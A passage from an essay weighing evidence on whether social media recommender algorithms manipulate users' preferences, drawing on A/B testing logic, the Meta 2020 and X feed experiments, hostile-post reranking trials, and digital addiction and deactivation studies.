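Some companies' systems fall between these designs. Pinterest's, for example, rewards recommendations that lead people to use the site in new ways later, but it doesn't plan a sequence of steps. The table covers only what companies have chosen to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's 2023 statement that open-sourcing the algorithm would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy" what X will probably show users. Even if he was right, nobody can tell from a ranking model's code why a company kept that version and dropped others.

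### Whether the gain would be too small to find

Freitas-Groff objects that even a system with a long horizon might gain too little from changing people, because of noise and because it can gain more easily by serving their present tastes.

Noise is less of an obstacle when a company can average over many people. One person's viewing varies so much from week to week that a slight change in her tastes would be invisible, but a company can compare two large groups. If the standard deviation of use between people is as large as the average, the company would need about 160,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in average use at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 16 million in each group to detect a 0.1% difference. YouTube had enough users for either comparison in 2019, when it had two billion a month.

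A model that learns from ordinary records has a harder task, because it has to work out which recommendation caused a change. YouTube's recommender chose from roughly 100 million videos. By the time a viewer's habits have shifted, she may have watched hundreds of them, all picked because the system already predicted she would like them. Noise is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model has learned how to change a particular person over several months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company could detect a small average effect on millions of people.

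The point about easier gains is more persuasive. A football fan will click on football today, whereas the gain from giving her a new taste is delayed and uncertain, and the attempt may lose clicks in the meantime. A company building its first recommender would be foolish to start by trying to change tastes. But large platforms have been improving their predictions of present tastes for years, and their remaining gains are small. Chen was proud of a nearly 1% increase in views, and OneRec raised the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54%. When gains are this small, even a slight gain from changing users could matter.

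But small gains can also have many other causes. YouTube attributed its own gains to reinforcement learning correcting a bias in the recommendations. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, the best long-horizon system got 2.4% more engagement than the myopic one and also recommended items of higher average quality. We would expect long-term engagement to rise if a system had learned to change its users, but also if it provided a better service.

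Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the degree to which undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". They also explained that companies could miss such influence because a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences could still seem to perform well by the usual measures, as long as the person stayed engaged.

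### Selection by live tests

A platform can favour changes in its users even if no model plans them. Companies choose between versions of a recommender by running live comparisons called A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old version or the new one, often for several weeks.

Suppose a new version serves people's present tastes slightly worse, so they click 0.5% less than the comparison group in the first week. But it also gradually changes people, and the difference improves by 0.4 percentage points each week. The weekly results are −0.5%, −0.1%, +0.3% and +0.7%. If the company stops the test after two weeks, the new version is behind by an average of 0.3%, and the company drops it. After four weeks, it is ahead by an average of 0.1%, and the company keeps it.

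Both versions could be entirely myopic, because the length of the test determines how far ahead effects count. The staff who read the results needn't know why the new version won, but it is in use because it changed users. Without that change, it would have lost every week. This distinguishes Russell's claim from the claim that feeds change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop had a similar effect on their toy learners, which began to act for the sake of later rounds although their reward covered only the current one.

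Carroll and colleagues write that a designer who chooses a recommender is also implicitly choosing "to induce specific internal states in users". If the choice depends on engagement over several weeks, versions that leave people in states where they engage more have an advantage. Companies do measure longer-term engagement. Kuaishou trained OneRec on immediate responses, but in tests on live users it also reported an increase in a seven-day measure of how long users stay with the app.

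Selection of this kind is much cruder than learning. A test produces one result for a whole version, while training adjusts a model after millions of separate responses. Testing can favour a version that changes people on average, but it is poorly suited to finding the sequence of posts that would change a particular person. It also misses slow changes. A two-year shift in someone's politics affects a four-week test only if the first few weeks of the shift already make her click more.

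Winning a long test also doesn't show that a version changed anyone's preferences. People may take a few weeks to find a useful new feature, or to discover channels they would always have liked. A company could narrow down the explanation by moving everyone back to the old version after the test. If the new version had simply shown people better posts, the two test groups should start behaving alike almost at once. If a difference persisted, the users themselves would have changed, though the change might be in their habits or knowledge rather than their preferences.

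### How creators adapt

The two groups in a test choose from practically the same pool of videos, so the test also can't show what happens once creators respond to the winning version. Until March 2012, according to the New York Times, YouTube's recommender favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and creators responded with exaggerated titles and lurid thumbnails. YouTube then gave more weight to watch time, and a month later it let all creators earn money from advertisements. Views fell, but watch time rose. The changes suited people who already made long and provocative videos, including far-right commentators with video essays and podcasts, although YouTube had not made them for these people's benefit.

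Creators can also plan to change viewers when the ranking model can't. The New York Times describes far-right creators who knew that complaining about left-wing bias in a *Star Wars* film might win over film fans, and that a gamer ranting about feminism might win over other gamers. Videos that crossed genres in this way suited Reinforce when it started steering viewers towards new subjects. The creators intended to change people's politics, while the recommender only had to predict that viewers would keep watching. By 2018, left-wing creators were copying the far-right creators' combative style. Caleb Cain, the article's main subject, had watched far-right channels for years and gradually found some of these left-wing creators persuasive. The article is a journalist's account centred on one man, so it illustrates how creators could change viewers but doesn't show how often they do.

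The rewards for creators add another round of selection. A creator who turns casual viewers into devoted followers gets more views and money, and other creators copy the method. A myopic recommender helps by showing followers the creator's next video, because they are likely to click on it. But creators and the platform have different objectives. A creator who wins followers from a rival profits even if the total time people spend on the platform stays the same. Some of the resulting changes in users would therefore not increase the quantity that the recommender maximizes.

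### What "the algorithm" refers to

Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind. If "the algorithm" means the trained model that ranks posts, public evidence supports only part of this claim. YouTube and Facebook have used models that were rewarded for later engagement, so influencing users' future behaviour could increase those models' reward. But the published accounts don't show that the models learned to change what people want, and the newer designs at Kuaishou and X optimize for the user's response to the next item.

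The claim is more plausible if "the algorithm" means the whole process, including the model, the staff who test versions of it, and the creators who adapt to it. That process has a longer horizon than most of the models in it, and it can detect effects that would be lost in any one person's records. However, it doesn't fit Russell's comparison with a "rational entity" very well. The *OneRec Technical Report* mentions hundreds of competing goals at Kuaishou alone, and creators pursue their own audiences. A process with so many aims may push users in inconsistent directions. People are also involved at every stage, which affects who is responsible for the result.

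The wider meaning changes which remedies would work. A company that trained its ranking model only on immediate responses would not reward the model for planning, but it could still end up selecting versions that change users if it judged each version by several weeks of engagement. Shorter tests would weaken that selection, but they would also make it harder for the company to notice a feed that people enjoy for a week and then regret.

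## Evidence on political opinions and polarization

Surveys can test part of step (4). If researchers randomly change some people's feeds, and those people's political views then differ from everyone else's, the feed must have changed their views. But this kind of experiment can't show why the ranking system chose the posts it did.

### Viewers on YouTube

In the first systematic studies of radicalization on YouTube, researchers started from a political video, recorded what YouTube recommended next, and repeated the process to see whether the chain led to more extreme channels. The examples in Quanta's article were informal versions of this method. The method shows where recommendations can lead, but not how many people follow them.

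Later studies used the browsing records of real viewers, which show what people watched but not whether the recommender led them to it. Someone who watches far-right videos might have searched for them even if YouTube had never suggested any. To address this problem, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots", automated viewers that copy a real person's history up to some point and then follow the recommender. Comparing the bot with the person helps to separate what the recommender promotes from what the person chooses. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this study and similar work on Google's search engine as finding little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only views they already share.

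These studies measured what people watched without measuring their beliefs. Liu and colleagues (2025) did examine polarization in their experiments, and found that short-term exposure to slanted recommendations had limited effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) group these experiments with other studies of simulated platforms. They call the results of such studies inconclusive and say those results may differ from what happens on real platforms.

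The YouTube research counts against the idea that the recommender routinely turns ordinary viewers into extremists. It is weaker evidence about slow change, because no short experiment can reproduce the years that Caleb Cain spent watching far-right channels. It also can't settle what happened in the past, since YouTube has changed its recommender several times.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

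Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the partnership's terms allowed Meta to reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, barred it from censoring findings, and gave the lead academics the final say over what they wrote.

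Three of the experiments, published in July 2023, directly tested changes to the feed. In one, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and in another they removed reshared posts. In the third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics.

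The changes made a large difference to what people saw. Users with a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. But NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three months of these changes "did not notably affect political attitudes". One of the researchers' hypotheses had been that a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

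These results count against the view that the daily ordering of posts keeps people polarized. If it did, three months without it should have had some effect, even during a bitter election.

A year after the chronological-feed study, five social scientists objected in a letter to the journal *Science* that the study had not accounted for emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm (Jackson 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*). According to Courthouse News, Meta made 63 such changes, starting at the beginning of November 2020, to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the critics estimated that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%.

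The comparison group was using the algorithm, so the emergency changes meant that for part of the study the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that was stricter than usual. This undermines the finding that the chronological feed exposed people to more untrustworthy content, since Facebook's normal algorithm might also have shown them more of it than the stricter version did. The effect on the attitude results is harder to judge, because the algorithm would have been closer to normal in the weeks before November. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, both groups still had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes probably affected both and distorted the comparison less.

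All three experiments also took something away from people who had already been using the algorithm, perhaps for years, and this limitation turned out to be more important.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues began a large-scale experiment on X without the company's cooperation. That same month, Russell told the Senate that researchers could not run such experiments. X let users choose between a chronological "Following" tab and an algorithmic "For you" tab, which hid some posts from accounts they followed and added others from accounts they didn't. Gauthier's team could therefore change people's feeds by paying them to stay on one tab.

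The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

This created two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could compare those who switched the algorithm on with those who didn't. Among people who had been using the algorithm, they could compare those who switched it off with those who kept it.

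Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. People who switched it on gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their engagement with X was 0.14 standard deviations higher.

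Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The combined index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, and not in the liberal direction. This group was about three times as large as the other, so a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to detect.

The raw percentages for the four groups show the pattern.

| Group | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Had no positive view of Zelensky | Followed a conservative account |
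|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the chronological feed | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Switched the algorithm on | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Stayed on the algorithmic feed | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Switched the algorithm off | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on or off gave much the same answers as people who had used it throughout. Only people who had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

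Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization, the gap between their warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The estimated effects on a measure combining the two were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations.

### Why switching off had no effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. They used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

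Suppose a woman who has only ever used the "Following" tab switches to "For you", sees a funny post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows him. If she later goes back to "Following", which shows posts from the accounts she follows, she will still see his posts even though the algorithm that first showed them to her is off.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. By the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological tab. There was no such difference before the experiment.

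This could explain the null results at Meta. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced which pages and people its users followed, those connections would have remained when the researchers switched the algorithm off. The experiment would then have shown no change in attitudes even if the algorithm had considerably affected them earlier. The null results aren't evidence of such an effect, though. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test switching the algorithm on at other platforms. On Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives, the algorithm may have less influence over whom people follow.

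Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit the explanation, because leaving cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced Trump's self-reported net vote, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. However, people who leave a platform also lose its arguments, jokes and messages from friends, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

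### How far the X result goes

The finding about switching the algorithm on rests on 1,206 people, because so few participants began on the chronological feed. They had chosen that feed, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the other participants. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they see, and might respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

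The persistence of the effect is also an inference, because it comes from comparing two different groups: people who switched the algorithm on, whose opinions changed, and people who switched it off, whose opinions did not. Nobody switched the algorithm on for seven weeks, switched it off again, and took a third survey months later to show whether the new opinions had lasted. Persistence is plausible because people rarely unfollow all the accounts they have added, but establishing it would require that third survey.

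Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the change, and Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The effects also depend on the platform and the moment. The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2023, when the company belonged to Elon Musk, who endorsed Trump about a year later. It can't separate what the algorithm did to maximize engagement from anything the company did for political reasons. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, which suggests that his preferences are not the whole explanation.

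The result also supports step (4) only if "preference" is used loosely enough to include opinions. A new view of the Trump investigations is a change of belief, and someone may give immigration a higher priority because her beliefs about it have changed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts if the user follows hostile people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) therefore changed the amount of hostility directly. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered X's "For you" feed before they saw it. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study in 2025.

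A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with no changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

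Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals are wide. The first group's runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. But the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

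Anger and sadness changed too, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but these effects were no longer significant by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues ended their follow-up with that survey, so the experiment can't show whether the change in participants' feelings about the other party lasted beyond it.

This result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding of no effect on affective polarization, because the two studies tested different changes. Moving from a chronological to an algorithmic feed changes many things at once, and people see some hostile posts on either one. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and left the rest of the feed alone. A feed can therefore be designed to make people colder or warmer towards the other side. But X's algorithm had no measurable effect on those feelings in 2023 compared with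 a chronological feed, even though Milli and colleagues found that it favoured hostile political tweets earlier that year.

### Six months with a different algorithm

Stray and colleagues tested on several platforms whether such effects last. Jonathan Stray, the lead author, works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. The team invited researchers to propose alternative ranking algorithms, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and ran three of the entries along with two algorithms of its own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X on participants' desktop computers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included another presidential election. It had 9,386 participants, about 2,700 of whom kept the platforms' normal ranking.

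| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) | Change in minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and fearmongering | −0.042* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | −0.020 | +0.36* |
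| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | +0.19 |

An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by a very small amount, 0.027 standard deviations, which is less than a quarter of the opinion shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party averaged around 40 points out of 100 and narrowed by about 1.5 points, but this result alone is significant only at the 10% level. Part of the narrowing seems to have come from people feeling less warm towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. General trust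 in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and well-being didn't change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although dropout rates were similar across groups. Many participants did much of their scrolling on phones, where the extension didn't work, so the same algorithms would probably have larger effects if a platform adopted them. The estimated effect was about half as large, and not significant, among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, which hints that much of the effect may come from X.

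Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Stray and colleagues present these as averages across the five algorithms, but they are almost identical to the figures they report for the two bridging algorithms alone. Weighting the results in the table by the number of people in each group gives an average increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes. Whether time on X increases also depends on the algorithm, since Diverse Approval reduced it by half a minute a day.

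Changing the ranking for six months moved people's feelings about the other party slightly in the intended direction. This makes it harder to argue that earlier experiments found so little only because they were too short. However, the algorithms in this experiment were milder than the one Piccardi and colleagues used, and most didn't push hostile posts down.

### Causes outside the feed

According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, or roughly 24 points in total. The rise began long before social media feeds existed, so something else started it and sustained it for many years, though feeds may have added to it since. Polarization has also been growing over the long term in other countries.

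The effects in these experiments are small by comparison. The 1.5-point effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would undo about two and a half years of the trend, and the 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found would undo about three years. Stray and colleagues say that changing algorithms won't solve longstanding polarization by itself, and that escaping it will require changes across all of society.

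*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Facebook that users' own choices limit their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking does. The X experiment complicates this finding because the algorithm influenced whom users followed, which is one of the most important of those choices. A study that treats whom people follow as entirely their own choice will underestimate the algorithm's effect.

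Experiments on individuals could also miss a larger effect. When researchers change one person's feed, the feeds of her friends, her representatives in Congress and the journalists she reads stay the same. If feeds have made politicians harsher because harsh posts spread further, people in both the treatment and comparison groups will still see those politicians on television. Stray and colleagues expect that an algorithm applied to all of a platform's users would have a greater effect than they measured, partly because creators would adapt to it. This is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. The experiments do not rule out a large effect on politics as a whole, nor do they provide evidence of one.

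### Whether extreme users are more predictable

Russell claims that feeds push people towards extremes because extreme users are easier to predict. The X experiment gives little support to the idea that feeds have this effect. If the algorithm had been moving people towards the extreme of their own side, Democrats should have moved left and affective polarization should have risen. Instead, opinions shifted in only one direction, mostly among people who were already open to the change. The algorithm promoted activists from each person's own side, to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents, but Democrats' views hardly changed.

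D'Ignazi and colleagues provide some of the first evidence on predictability. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles about a single event, two from each of five groups of outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each person had to click on one article and could then say whether they would like or share it. Because the lists were in random order, the clicks reflected people's tastes and a slight preference for articles near the top.

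People in the political centre were the most consistent, choosing an article from a centrist outlet roughly 40% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. People at the extremes chose articles matching their own position about one and a half times as often as chance would predict. In this experiment, news from centrist outlets was the category Russell had found hard to imagine in his book, one that die-hard centrists would reliably click on.

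This doesn't refute him. A far-left reader who divides her clicks between far-left and moderately left articles is fairly predictable, but she would score lower on this measure than a centrist with only one category to choose from. Participants also saw each article labeled as leaning left, right or neither, and unlike people on a real feed, they couldn't refuse to click. But the experiment gives no reason to assume that extreme users are more predictable.

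Extreme users differed more clearly in how active they were. After clicking, about half of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with between 30% and 40% of everyone else. D'Ignazi and colleagues then tested how this affects rankings in a second experiment, in which 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. One version ranked articles by clicks alone and showed everyone the same list. The other kept separate lists for the left, centre and right, and gave an article 101 points for a click followed by a like or share and 1 point for a click alone.

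Under the second version, which combined separate lists with extra points for likes and shares, people on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. The most active users pushed extreme articles up the lists, and less extreme users then clicked on them. In the version based on clicks alone, centrist articles had been near the top. Because the second version made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more, though the team's simulations suggest that separate lists had the stronger effect on polarization. The experiment measured clicks and did not test whether people's beliefs changed.

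The ranking in this experiment simply added up the points users gave each article. It had no model of any user and could not plan. Extreme articles rose because extreme users gave more points. If real feeds work similarly, Russell may be right that they favour extreme material, but the cause would be how active strong partisans are rather than how predictable they are.

The opinion changes on X don't require planning by the algorithm either. The algorithm favoured posts with very large numbers of likes, many of those posts came from conservative activists, and some users followed the activists and came to agree with them. A myopic system would have promoted the same posts even if they had never changed anyone's mind. The best evidence that a deployed feed has lastingly changed political opinions is therefore evidence of a side effect. To support Russell's explanation, someone would have to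 show that the algorithm treated persuadable users differently because persuading them increased their later engagement, and nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

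## Evidence on tastes, habits and compulsive use

Feeds may influence everyday wants more than politics. A person's views on immigration are rooted in her family, work and party, but few people have firm views on what to watch after dinner or how often to pick up the phone. If deployed recommenders have changed what people want, the change should be easier to find in these everyday tastes and habits.

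### Ratings, prices and playlists

Some recommenders show users a prediction of how they will rate each item, such as four and a half stars for a television programme. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's judgments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes straight after watching, and their ratings moved towards the displayed prediction. This effect is called anchoring, in which people start from a figure they have just seen and don't adjust far enough away from it. Recommendations can also affect how much people will pay, which *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* examines.

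A viewer who answers 4 instead of 3 may have enjoyed the programme more, or she may have been unsure what counts as a 3 and copied the number the system showed. A rating given on the spot doesn't show which happened, or whether she would choose a similar programme a month later with no number on the screen. The experiments therefore show that a recommender can change what people report about their tastes, but they don't establish a change in preferences.

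Anchoring makes one earlier worry concrete. Suppose a system displays a predicted rating of 4.5, and a user who would otherwise have given 3.5 gives 4.2. The system's error is 0.3 instead of 1.0, so its predictions look more accurate although it has learned nothing about her. But most social feeds don't display predicted ratings. The closest equivalent is the like count under a post, which a chronological feed would also show.

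MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, which draws on a study of music, claims that recommendations "actually shape" preferences as well as reflect them. A common worry is that personalization narrows what people listen to and watch. But play counts can't distinguish a change in what someone wants from a change in what her service offers.

Personalization can broaden consumption as well as narrow it. In models and simulations of online shops, recommendations can concentrate sales on a few products or spread them more widely, depending mainly on which products they make prominent. YouTube's Reinforce recommender and Pinterest's reward for new uses of the site both raised engagement by leading people to things beyond what they already watched or saved.

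Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers' digital lives at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette about a keen gamer whose feed was full of games, fast-cut film clips, and advertisements for sports betting and online gambling. The gambling may have been new to him. If he took up betting, the feed would have helped create the desire, but Weinstein saw only what the feed showed him.

### Separating habit from temptation

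The evidence on how much people use their phones is better. For Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, addiction combines two things. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, in which she uses more today than she would have chosen for herself in advance. Their model represents habit as a stock that builds up with use and fades with time:

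next period's habit stock = ρ × (this period's habit stock + this period's use)

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habits last longer. A larger stock makes her enjoy each additional minute more. Temptation is a separate term, γ, the extra value she places on each minute when the moment comes but not when she plans ahead. A person can have a strong habit and no temptation, like someone who reads every night and is glad of it.

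To measure the two separately, the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020. An app on participants' Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Because browsers were included, "social media" only loosely describes what the experiment measured.

The first treatment tested for habit. A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If people decided afresh each time whether to use the apps, their use should have returned to normal once the payments ended.

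Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who took her own habits into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments, but before the bonus began they cut down by only 12% of what the model implies for someone who acts on that knowledge.

The second treatment tested for self-control problems by letting people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. For most of them, the limit was hard to override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they had no self-control problem, since the limits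 only take options away.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than double the effect of the limits because habit amplifies the effect of temptation. As a rough illustration, suppose that each minute a person gives up eventually reduces habitual use by another 0.54 minutes, that this reduction leads to a further one 0.54 times as large, and so on. A cut of 22 minutes then grows to 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48.

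The economists observed the 22-minute figure directly, but the 48-minute figure depends on the model. If fading habits were adding to the effect of the limits, that effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The economists suggest that people lost some motivation, which is possible, but the experiment still never directly showed the larger figure. People also had help in the surveys to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the team expects that limits offered without this help would have had less effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults, however, raises the estimate.

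Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the resulting loss at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform provides its American users with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off for having it.

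The bonus result also bears on whether a recommender could gain by changing its users. About a third of the paid reduction, 19 of 56 minutes a day, persisted over the following three weeks. If habits form as easily as they fade, a new version of a feed that added 10 minutes a day for three weeks, and was then withdrawn, would still add about 3 minutes a day over the next three weeks. In a long live test, some of that gain would count in the new version's favor, though the experiment doesn't show that any company has selected a feed for building habits.

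### What happens when people leave

Experiments on giving up social media test whether people feel better without it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which was part of the research partnership with Meta around the 2020 election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, while the others received $25 to deactivate them for only the first week. Because both groups had signed up to deactivate, participants were less likely to report feeling better simply because they thought they should.

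People who left Facebook for the extra five weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the gain was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes the study tested. Either effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

| Experiment | What people did | Improvement in mood or well-being (standard deviations) |
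|---|---|---|
| Earlier Facebook trial | Left for four weeks | 0.09 |
| Digital addiction study, bonus | Cut use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks | 0.09 |
| Digital addiction study, limits | Cut use by 22 minutes a day | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Facebook, 2020 | Left for five extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | Left for five extra weeks | 0.041 |

The experiments used different questions, so the table gives only a rough comparison. In the digital addiction study, the gain came mostly from better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety.

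Phone records help explain why the 2020 effects were small. People who left Instagram gained 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. Those who left Facebook gained 37 minutes but spent only about 9 of them off their phones. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. If all of these are equally bad for people, swapping one for another would show no benefit. Consistent with this, *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) found that people who restricted digital media in general reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress, while those who restricted only social media gained little and reported more negative emotion.

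Other trials couldn't show what a real reduction in use would do, because hardly anyone cut back. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports that Andrea Howard and her co-authors asked young adults who averaged nearly three hours a day on social media to limit themselves to about 30 minutes. Only 10% managed it in even one week. In a further study with a one-hour limit and daily reminders, only two of the 229 participants met the target every day. Well-being didn't improve in any of the four studies.

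This failure doesn't prove addiction, because people who ignore a 30-minute target set by someone else may be struggling to control their use, or may just want to talk to their friends. Howard thinks it happened partly because the participants weren't especially motivated to change. In the digital addiction study, where people chose their own limits and the app enforced them, use fell.

### The dispute about adolescents

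In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch argue that social media does serious harm. They cite a meta-analysis that combined the results of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants and found that cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. They also describe a trial in which 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut back became less depressed and less anxious, and slept better.

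The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies of social media use and mental health and found an average effect of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting back on social media would improve mental health. Haidt and Rausch reply that he mixed very short breaks with longer ones. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, and longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes another review in which abstaining had no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction.

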